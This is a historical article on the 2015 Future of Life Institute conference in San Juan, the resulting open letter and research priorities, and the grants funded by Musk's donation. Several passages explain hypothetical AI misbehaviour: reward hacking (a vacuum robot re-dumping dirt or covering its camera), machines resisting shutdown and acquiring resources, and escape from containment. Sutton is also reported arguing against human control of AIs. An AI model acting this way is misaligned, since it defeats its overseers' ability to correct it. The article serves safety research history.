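# The 2015 Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI

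## The meeting in San Juan, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit less than a year old with a volunteer staff, held a closed conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The roughly 80 attendees were AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, philosophers, and people worried about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want and is good for society. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out what that research might be. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research in January, and FLI announced the first grants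 that summer.

### Before the meeting

The nearest precedent was a panel of 2008-09. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He commissioned a study of "long-term AI futures" and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel had 25 members, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes its three groups, one on near-term opportunities and concerns, one on more speculative long-term outcomes, and one on law and ethics. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on limits to their own experiments with recombinant DNA.

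The computer scientists saw no need for limits. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would bring a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability. Some members wanted to reassure the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Selman later told The New Yorker, in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), that the general view was that the idea was interesting but academic, and not going to happen. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, was less comfortable and thought it was hubris to be 99 per cent certain of fifty safe years.

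Most of the people giving the warnings worked outside the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI at the Singularity Institute in California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. AI researchers seldom met either of them, and much of the contact they did have came through Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn met Yudkowsky in 2009, was persuaded, and found that almost nobody of influence was listening. One of his responses was to invest in AI companies. He approached Demis Hassabis after a conference talk in early 2011, later invested in Hassabis's company DeepMind and joined its board, then did much the same at another AI start-up, Vicarious. Tallinn explained that he invested so he could "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about AI safety,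 which is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm their makers did not intend.

It remained a tiny subject. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Nate Soares, by then the institute's director, counted fewer than five people who had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what people want.)

Concerns about AI drew more publicity in 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, argued that a machine much cleverer than people could be very hard to control and that research on how to control one should start early. Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could mean the end of the human race. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes both men. Musk also compared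 building AI to "summoning the demon" at an MIT event, a line that TechRadar's *With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon* reprinted years later. Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, and remarks like these could annoy people in the field as easily as persuade them.

FLI officially launched on 24 May 2014 with a panel moderated by the actor Alan Alda, according to Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014). The panel covered synthetic biology and genetics as much as AI. In September the institute hosted Bostrom at Harvard (Future of Life Institute, *Nick Bostrom*, 2014). The San Juan meeting was its first conference.

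### Who organised it and who came

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), hosted the meeting, but most of the scientific organising committee came from within AI. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists its eleven members, who included all three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's research director Peter Norvig, Horvitz and Selman from the old AAAI panel, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Tallinn, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded, provided money and organisational support. Tallinn called DeepMind, one of the field's most prominent companies, "instrumental" in organising the event.

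The organisers admitted no press and applied the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. FLI's stricter version barred people from sharing anyone else's talk or statements without permission. FLI's public notice, *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January, six days after the participants left.

No single list of participants is complete. FLI published a booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), and a group photograph with 79 names under it, but the two differ. Five people have a biography but are missing from the photograph: the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the investor Luke Nosek, Betsy Masiello of Google's policy team, the mathematician Benja Fallenstein and Russell's student Nicholas Hay. The writer Sam Harris, JB Straubel of Tesla, Sam Teller, Riva-Melissa Tez, Mason Hartman and Marilyn Thompson are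 in the photograph but have no biography. The photograph is better evidence of attendance, though someone who attended could have missed it. Horvitz and Norvig appear in neither, so they probably helped to plan the meeting but did not attend.

Google had the largest company contingent, with at least ten people. Besides the DeepMind founders, it included Ilya Sutskever, a neural-network researcher who had trained under Geoffrey Hinton, and Kent Walker, the company's general counsel. Vicarious sent its founders. The academics included Russell and Selman; Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, then president of AAAI; Richard Sutton of Alberta, known for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward by trial and error; Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon; and Francesca Rossi of Padua, president of the field's main international conference. Five of the 25 members of the AAAI panel are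 in the photograph. Neither list includes Hinton, Yann LeCun or Yoshua Bengio, the best-known figures in deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind most of the recent progress.

The economists included Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT and Robin Hanson of George Mason University. Law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck also attended. About a dozen people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, came from the three institutes that worked on risk, at Oxford, Berkeley and Cambridge. The students included Paul Christiano, who was doing a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt, who was studying machine learning at Stanford; and Owain Evans, who was in MIT's linguistics and philosophy department. All three went on to work on AI safety. Howie Lempel came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which later joined Musk in paying for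 the grants. Musk attended too, and was probably the only participant whose presence would have been news by itself.

### The program

The first full day began with a review talk on each of four themes: law, economics, the route to human-level AI, and the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session, usually with a few 20-minute talks and a panel. The early afternoons were free for "breakout sessions on the beach". The organisers scheduled the most contentious subject, the intelligence explosion, late on the second day. They asked the panel before it not to discuss whether machines would have goals or what would happen once machines reached human level.

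Early in the meeting, Russell made the case for worrying about AI in his review talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded at what they were trying to do. One slide imagined an alien civilisation writing to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message.

Russell argued that a machine can do harm if its objective leaves out some of what people care about. A capable optimiser will give up any amount of the omitted thing for a slightly better score on the stated objective, so the omitted thing often ends up at an extreme value. This argument did not depend on malice, on robots, or on superintelligence being close. Tallinn illustrated it with an example borrowed from Russell. A self-driving car told to reach its destination as fast as possible will arrive with sick passengers and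 the police in pursuit. Adding the speed limit hardly helps, because the instructions still don't cover acceleration or braking. Russell added that a machine is more likely to reach its goal, whatever the goal is, if it keeps running, keeps that goal intact, and acquires more computing power and money. This behaviour is dangerous in a powerful machine whose goal is slightly wrong.

Russell was more tentative about remedies. The aim was "provably beneficial" AI, and the same slide asked how to get it. A system cannot be completely sealed off from the world if anyone is to use it. Having one superintelligent program check the design of another helps only if checking a decision-maker is easier than being one, which is an open question. Russell put most hope in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. In the cooperative version,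 the machine starts out very uncertain about what humans want, and it explores cautiously if it is also risk-averse. The obvious difficulty is that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and disagree with one another. But there is an enormous record of human behaviour to learn from, and there are practical reasons to build such a system, since even quite stupid machines in homes and on roads will need something similar.

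Russell responded to people who thought human-level AI would never arrive by recalling that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. Russell needed only to argue that breakthroughs are hard to predict and that a non-negligible chance of one in the medium term is reason enough to start work, not that AI experts are wrong about AI, which one anecdote cannot show. His reply to the charge of Luddism was probably the one best suited to this audience. Containment is a normal part of fusion research, and nobody calls it "the ethics of fusion". Russell thought control should be a normal part of AI in the same way.

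The economics session, on Saturday afternoon, was about what people could do now to get the economic benefits of AI with few unwanted effects on the labour market. Participants did not need a view on superintelligence to discuss this. The speakers were McAfee, James Manyika of McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. Osborne spoke about the effect of automation on employment, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015).

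On Sunday morning, Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of Vicarious gave the talks on whether human-level AI would happen, when, and by what route, whether engineering, a detailed simulation of a brain, or something else. The fullest posted answer is Sutton's *Creating Human-level AI*, from the day before. Sutton put the chance at 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040, with a 10 per cent chance of never, and called this an educated guess. Sutton argued in more detail about method. In chess, Go, language and vision, researchers had believed that human ideas were the key, but large-scale search or learning from data had done better each time. Sutton therefore expected progress from general methods that use growing computer power. The forecast for Go was still too slow. Sutton extended the trend line to a computer world champion in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the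 world's strongest players, in March 2016.

Sutton also disagreed with much of the room about what to do. In Sutton's view, many of those present were trying to make slavery work, but a mind that serves only because it is forced to is an adversary, and a superintelligent slave would be a superintelligent adversary. Sutton wanted people to accept that they would not control all AIs, to share power with them through law and custom, and to include them in their "circle of empathy". This is hard to reconcile with Russell's program, though perhaps less so than it seems, because a machine that truly wants what people want is not serving against its will and so is not a slave by Sutton's definition. But Russell wanted to secure the machine's goals before anyone trusted it with power, and Sutton thought control on that scale was unlikely to be possible.

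The Sunday afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The panel was to consider likely outcomes, whether anyone could contain the resulting system, and what to do now to improve the odds. Bostrom, in *The Road Ahead*, began with surveys of four groups of experts. Their combined median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 (the same date as Sutton's) and 90 per cent by 2075. Bostrom considered it equally important to ask how long the step from human level to strong superintelligence would take. It might take decades or days, and if it took days there would be little time to correct a mistake.

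Much of the rest of Bostrom's talk was practical. He said the field needed theoretical progress on control, safety experts whom companies could hire, and AI projects aware enough of the risk to want to hire them. He also proposed a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and thought it compatible with commercial rewards along the way. Near the end, he showed the audience, which included Musk, a slide of research infrastructure needs for the next two years. It named the Oxford, Berkeley and Cambridge institutes and FLI.

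In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, who had chaired the earlier panel, gives the best account of how opinion within AI had changed. Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel's members thought the issue deserved careful study but was not very urgent, and they found the warnings from outside alarmist. Five years later, a "good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently. Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that some other system would supply a description of the world, but none had been able to. Now that systems were starting to see and hear, the older work could be put to use all at once. Few had predicted this progress in perception, and many researchers had given up on neural networks.

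Selman saw no consensus on what to do. The comparison with the biologists of 1975 was discouraging, because their experiments posed an immediate danger to people in the laboratory, and physical containment removed much of that danger. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly ban face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that a driverless car needs. Selman preferred to build safeguards into systems, either as provable limits on behaviour or as separate modules that monitor a running program, and presented these as interesting research problems, as the open letter would too.

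Tallinn, speaking in the same session, criticized both sides. Tallinn said that people who worried about AI should write code and formal models, or others would go on mistaking their work for "post-modernist babbling", and that AI researchers should give up a dozen or so bad arguments, such as the claim that people have always predicted the end of the world. Tallinn pointed out that Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere before the first nuclear test, and that nobody thinks of them as cranks. Musk, the last speaker on the list, posted no materials.

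The Monday session on law and ethics covered how to improve legislation for autonomous systems, who should be liable when they go wrong, and what rules should apply to military and financial ones. As an example, the organisers said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, the manufacturers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved. The speakers were the psychologist Joshua Greene; Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons; and Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Walker of Google sat on the panel.

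### What participants recalled

People who attended described the meeting warmly. Soares had expected to have to argue that superintelligent machines were a serious risk at all, but he found quick consensus that "many challenges lie ahead" and a wish to work on them together. Tegmark told The New Yorker that someone had suggested putting Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that by the time of Bostrom's session people were ready to listen to one another. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that most of the AI researchers present put the odds of human-level machines within their lifetimes above 50 per cent. They also laughed hard at the claim that people who worry about AI do not understand computers.

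Others remembered, or at least emphasised, a more modest agreement. Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, saw no big split between AI researchers and safety researchers, but suspected a wider one between people working on remote theoretical questions and people working on applied ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote mostly about jobs, liability and systems that nobody can understand, and thought human-level AI was at least decades away. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, a member of the organising committee, said in WIRED's report, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), that the worries that needed attention in the next few years were the prosaic ones. A researcher could accept the consensus Soares described and still think an intelligence explosion very unlikely.

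There are two reasons to discount these accounts a little. The first is that nearly everyone who wrote them either organised the meeting or already worked on AI risk, and so had good reason to want it to have gone well. The second is that many of the guests may have agreed with the open letter before they arrived. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone had signed the letter by the end. But in the posted text of his Sunday talk, Tallinn already thanks people in the room for signing. He also describes an essay from July 2014 as having appeared "earlier this year", so he probably wrote the text in December. If so, the meeting brought together people who were at least open to the idea, rather than converting sceptics.

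The confidentiality rule makes the matter hard to settle. Speakers posted material for 13 of the 17 talks on the program, but not for those by Musk, Calo, Vladeck and Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. FLI released no transcript of the panels. One panel included Legg, who was building general AI at DeepMind, and Yudkowsky, who thought that building it would turn out badly by default, but what they said to each other is not public. Tegmark did not say how many researchers answered the question about human-level AI, or whether they answered by ballot or by a show of hands.

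## The open letter and its research priorities

The open letter came with a longer paper, the research priorities document. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drafted it, with major input from Janos Kramar of FLI and Richard Mallah of the company Cambridge Semantics. In the version of 23 January 2015, Russell and colleagues thank 17 people for feedback, including Hassabis, Horvitz, Brynjolfsson and Calo. Work on the paper began before the conference, and one of its references has an access date of 27 November 2014, five weeks earlier. According to a post on the blog of CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, the priorities resulted from the conference, but that is probably truer of the revisions than of the first draft.

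### Dates and signatures

FLI published the letter on 11 January 2015, the date of Galef's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). On the same day, the Cambridge risk centre CSER reported over 70 signatories in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). This is close to the number of people at the meeting, though the early signatories also included Horvitz and Norvig, who probably did not attend. A day later, The Register reported more than 150 signatories in *Hawking and friends* (2015), while *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), a news agency report, gave the number as "hundreds".

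FLI's page for the letter now gives its date as 28 October 2015, nine months too late. The winter 2015 issue of AI Magazine printed the letter from Russell and colleagues with an editor's note putting the number of signatures at nearly 7,000. In 2026 the counter on FLI's page showed 11,251, while the text below it still read "over 8,000".

The total number of signatures is weak evidence about what AI researchers thought. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review them, according to its *Signatories* (2016). These checks help show that a signature is genuine, but not that the signatory knows anything about AI. The magazine's editor listed filmmakers, students and health-care professionals among the signatories. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, wrote that thousands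 of AI researchers had endorsed their agenda, counting this letter together with a later one on autonomous weapons. This letter's total cannot establish that claim. The names near the top of the list are better evidence because they include many of the field's leaders.

### What people agreed to by signing

The letter that Russell and colleagues signed is four paragraphs long, and much of it is a cheerful account of progress in AI. Speech recognition, image classification and driverless cars had begun to work. Small improvements were now worth large sums, which drew in more investment. The signatories therefore recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask for a pause or a law, or forecast when human-level AI would arrive. The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety"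 or "superintelligence", and the nearest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

The letter's signatories said that AI had until then concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and that studying AI's effects on society was a significant expansion of the field. On this view, an AI researcher's job includes asking whether a system's goal is a good one.

People who disagreed about almost everything else could accept the open letter. Yudkowsky and Hawking signed it, and so did Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, none of whom appears on the lists of attendees. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed. Walsh, another early signatory, joked in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (2015) that AI researchers had spent the last 30 or 40 years predicting that threatening AI was 30 or 40 years away, and gave the same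 estimate. Walsh was more concerned about autonomous weapons and jobs.

Journalists soon disagreed about what the signatures meant. The BBC headlined its report *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, which nobody had pledged, though the report itself was milder. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the headline a falsehood but overcorrected by presenting superintelligence as a concern of very few researchers. Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm public alarm and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage lender's program that breaks privacy law by examining too much of an applicant's data. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and a subject for "a few people" to study. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was also dismayed by the press's focus on it. But Musk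 talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover when he announced his $10 million the same week, and the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

The letter's text is so broad that the signatures arguably show little agreement. A person might have signed out of concern about unemployment or autonomous weapons, or because research is hard to oppose. Signing also didn't commit anyone to changing what they worked on. The founders of Vicarious both signed, yet the company was doing nothing about superintelligence, according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015).

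The best reply is that agreement on research was the purpose. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that sceptics and believers largely agreed that a few bright people should start on the problem while everyone else avoided panic and bans. LeCun had called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", but also thought that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for precautions and guidelines. Horvitz thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised the essay as showing that researchers agree "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

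That summary leaves out Alexander's main reservation. He saw serious differences over urgency, which depended on whether people could deal with the problem when they came to it or whether events might move too fast. He also saw less evidence than he wanted that most AI researchers understood the second possibility. The objection therefore seems right about superintelligence, since the signatures show hardly any agreement on it, but wrong about research.

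The members of the AAAI panel of 2008-09, though sceptical, had already shared a sense that more work on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. In 2015, many of the field's best-known people publicly endorsed a similar view by signing the open letter, which had a list of research problems attached.

### The short-term agenda

The short-term half of the research priorities document begins with economics and law. Russell and colleagues wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and better measures than GDP per person for a heavily automated economy. They also wanted to know what makes a population flourish without work, citing the aristocrats of antiquity and many present-day citizens of Qatar. The legal questions covered liability for driverless cars, privacy, and whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons.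 Economists and lawyers could study most of these questions without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The computer science part is organised around four ways in which a system can fail, each with a question that an engineer might ask:

| Area | Question | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that the system has certain formal properties |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Avoid unwanted behaviour in a system that meets its formal requirements |
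| Security | (none given) | Prevent deliberate manipulation by outsiders |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Keep meaningful human control once the system is running |

Verification already worked for some ordinary software. The core of the seL4 operating system, for example, came with a mathematical proof that it met its specification. Russell and colleagues hoped to do the same for AI systems made of separate modules, by proving something about each module and combining the results. But a programmer knows exactly what machine an ordinary program will run on, whereas a robot's designer only partly knows the robot's surroundings, so it may be more practical to prove that the robot acts correctly given the information it has.

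Learning makes this harder. The usual guarantee for a learning program is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate will be no higher than ε. Russell and colleagues complained that such guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and still need far too much data. Under a standard bound, a program that picks one of N possible rules because it fits all the training examples needs about (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights, small even for 2015, has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so guaranteeing an error rate of 1 per cent would take about 2.2 billion examples. The guarantee would also not hold for cases drawn from a different source than the training data.

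A theorem proved about a system will have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and a system that satisfies it can still go wrong in two ways.

The assumptions φ may be false. For example, a proof that a cleaning robot stays upright on dry floors doesn't guarantee that it will on wet ones. The robot may also meet the requirements ψ and still do something its owner hates. Sometimes this happens only because φ is false. If φ assumes there are no small pets, a robot that removes every small loose object from the floor may also remove a hamster. In other cases, ψ is the wrong requirement.

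The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot scores one point for each gram it collects, and the floor has ten grams of dirt on it, cleaning the whole floor earns ten points. But if the robot can also empty its container onto the floor, it can earn ten more points by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. After a hundred rounds it has a thousand points from the same ten grams of dirt. A proof that the robot maximises dirt collected would be correct, but the requirement would still be wrong, because the score should depend on how clean the floor is.

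Proving that a system satisfies a specification ψ does not show that ψ itself is beneficial. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" against which to check ψ. Programmers find that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

The sections on security and control are more conventional. Hackers would increasingly target AI systems and use AI themselves, so the paper recommended both secure low-level software and machine learning that detects intrusions. On control, it treated automated cars as a test case for handing decisions back to a person, and called for research on how to direct a person's limited attention to the decisions where human judgement is most valuable. Similar concerns were already familiar in 1994, when Etzioni and Daniel Weld, who both signed the letter, argued that society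 would reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe.

### The long-term agenda

The second half of the paper covers AI that can learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. It keeps the same four headings, so a reader who has accepted the vacuum cleaner example can move on to superintelligence without meeting a new kind of problem. This structure was clever, and it was reasonable because most of the long-term problems are harder versions of the short-term ones.

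The distinctive problem in verification is a system that rewrites or replaces itself. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove the action safe, and it has to approve a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. This amounts to proving that its own axioms are trustworthy. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove even its own consistency. Giving the successor weaker axioms avoids the contradiction, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares at MIRI were working on this problem, and Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome it, or whether other verification methods would face the same problem.

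The validity section covers two groups of problems. The first is theoretical and close to MIRI's interests: how a machine with limited computing power should reason, how it should reason about a world that includes itself, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet worked out. The second concerns learning what people want. Nobody could write a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) that captured even a single body of law, and a literal version of the law would work badly because lawmakers rely on human judges to interpret what they write.

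A capable system that is rewarded for good results may instead manipulate the reward signal directly. This problem is related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Scoring the robot vacuum cleaner by how clean the floor looks to a camera works only until the robot finds that it can cover the camera.

Russell and colleagues suggested inverse reinforcement learning, the method Russell had favoured in San Juan, as one way to avoid writing the goal by hand. In January they described the method as assuming that the observed person is a reinforcement learner. In the magazine version they changed this to "rational or nearly rational". They also asked how a machine's learned version of a human concept would carry over to radically new situations, and noted that little work existed on this.

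"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" described it as unclear whether progress in AI would help attackers or defenders more. It suggested that if validity and control remained unsolved, it might be useful to build "containers" that limit what a system can affect. A container that works for any AI might prove too difficult to build, in which case engineers could design a system and its container together, so that each accounted for the other's weaknesses. Defenders would then have to consider attacks from inside the container as well as outside it.

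The control section addresses Russell's warning in San Juan about machines that keep themselves running and gather resources. The paper calls a system "corrigible" if it does not resist when people try to shut it down or change it, and describes research on such systems as both tractable and useful. It also proposes goals of deliberately limited scope, and experiments on simple systems that acquire resources. Another possibility is to have a machine discount the future steeply. If it halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, it gains almost nothing by spending a month acquiring computers.

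Russell and colleagues discussed the intelligence explosion last and gave no probability for it. They quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism alongside questions from Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford, including whether dangerous superintelligence is possible and how it might arise. They then recommended forecasting and theoretical work that could "extend or critique" what MIRI had begun, so researchers who rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion could contribute by explaining their objections.

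### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues argued for starting on the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance. They wrote that the chance that AI researchers will build such systems in the foreseeable future "need not be high, merely nonnegligible", just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify a modest premium.

The comparison with fire insurance is a little loose. A fire is itself the loss, whereas success in AI is a loss only if it goes badly. Insurance pays out when the house burns down, but research may find nothing. The argument therefore needs more numbers than the paper gives. Let p be the chance of success, q the chance that success leads to disaster if nobody does the research, r the share of that danger the research removes, and L the size of the loss. On a simple expected-value view, research costing C is worth funding if p × q × r × L is greater than C.

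As a purely illustrative example, assume that p and q are both 10 per cent and that a $10 million program removes a thousandth of the danger (r). The product of p, q and r is then one in 100,000, so the program pays for itself if the loss would exceed $1 trillion. A disaster for civilisation would cost far more than that, so the program would still pay for itself if one of the three numbers were ten times smaller. Budgets were also small at the time. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

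The insurance argument is weakest in its assumption that early research will help. If early researchers cannot tell what advanced AI will look like, their work may be nearly useless, and it could be better to wait. In December 2015, Robert Atkinson, the president of a Washington think tank, accused people like Russell and Tegmark of Luddism. They replied that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it was prudent to begin decades before anyone needed the answers. They added that their goal was to keep AI research going, since local failures of control could reduce public confidence in AI and slow the research down. The magazine version of the priorities document already had a new passage "vigorously" denying that the agenda was anti-AI. The case for starting early is a good reason to work on problems that are likely to arise in any design. It is a weaker reason to work on one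 particular design, and the insurance argument gives no way to tell the two kinds of research apart.

As of 2026, the most capable systems are large neural networks, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then adjust using human ratings and automatic scores. These systems are not built from separately specified modules and do not choose actions by proving theorems about them, so the proposals for component-by-component verification and for theorem provers that trust their own reasoning fit them badly. The problems of manipulated rewards, containment and shutdown apply to them directly, as does the problem of how learned concepts carry over to unfamiliar situations. Formal proof is still useful for the ordinary software around a model, including the software meant to contain it.

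## Musk's $10 million and the grants it paid for

Musk pledged $10 million on 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter appeared. Siegel (2015) reposted the announcement in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. In it, Musk gave the letter as his reason for donating: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Musk had been warning about AI for months and had just spent a long weekend with many of the people who signed. But the letter made the gift easier to defend, because he could present it as paying for research the field had asked for. The pledge was also large for the subject, enough to cover the budgets of both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for five years.

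### How FLI chose 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a public request for proposals (RFP) a week after the pledge. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) described two kinds of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small team for up to three years. Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would set up a research centre on AI policy and forecasting. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science.

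The topics came from the research priorities document, and work that only made AI more capable did not qualify. FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. Work on a near-term problem could also qualify if its solution looked like a first step towards a long-term solution. FLI wanted to fund work that the usual funders neglected, and it warned that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation or the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

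Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited the better applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). Outside experts then confidentially reviewed the full proposals, and a final panel met in late June to rank them and adjust their budgets. Tegmark announced the 37 winning teams on 1 July in *And the winners are…* (2015).

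Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). About one in eight received a grant, and FLI awarded about one-sixteenth of the money requested.

FLI kept the names of its outside reviewers secret, but Dario Amodei is known to have served on the first-round panel. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was then a scientific adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, the program's second funder. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants, making up about a ninth of all the winners. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

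Bostrom, Russell, Selman, Dietterich, Rossi, Roff, Evans, Christiano and Steinhardt had all been in San Juan, and their nine awards came to $2.84 million, or 42 per cent of the total. A large part of the money therefore went to people who were already interested in the subject. This is not good evidence of favouritism, since few people had thought about it and the same record could earn someone both an invitation and a grant.

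### Adding up the money

The usual figure for the first round is "about $7 million". FLI had set aside up to $6 million of Musk's money for it, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, for a total of up to $7,186,000. FLI's 2015 annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, but the 37 awards it lists add up to $6,704,830. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later summary, gives $6.5 million. That may be what FLI eventually paid out, because a committee reviewed the longer grants every year and could reduce or end them.

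Open Philanthropy's contribution did more than its size suggests because FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted a steady sum each year for one, two or three years, so if FLI funded any short projects, it would have money left over once they ended.

For example, suppose the panel likes some one-year projects that cost $600,000 in total. They use up part of the first year's $2 million, so the panel can only take on three-year projects costing $1.4 million a year:

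| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year projects | $0.6m | $0 | $0 | $0.6m |
| Three-year projects | $1.4m | $1.4m | $1.4m | $4.2m |
| Unspent | $0 | $0.6m | $0.6m | $1.2m |

Without a second funder, FLI would have turned away good three-year projects and still had $1.2 million unspent. If a second funder paid the $600,000, all of Musk's $2 million a year could go to three-year projects. The program would then spend $6.6 million instead of $4.8 million, so the $600,000 would add $1.8 million of research.

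In its 2015 rationale for the grant, Open Philanthropy described this problem and a second remedy, which was to look for one- and two-year projects that could spread their budgets over a longer period. Many applicants agreed, and Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy helped redesign the budgets. Because of the rule, FLI still had to issue a three-year grant later as three consecutive one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire.

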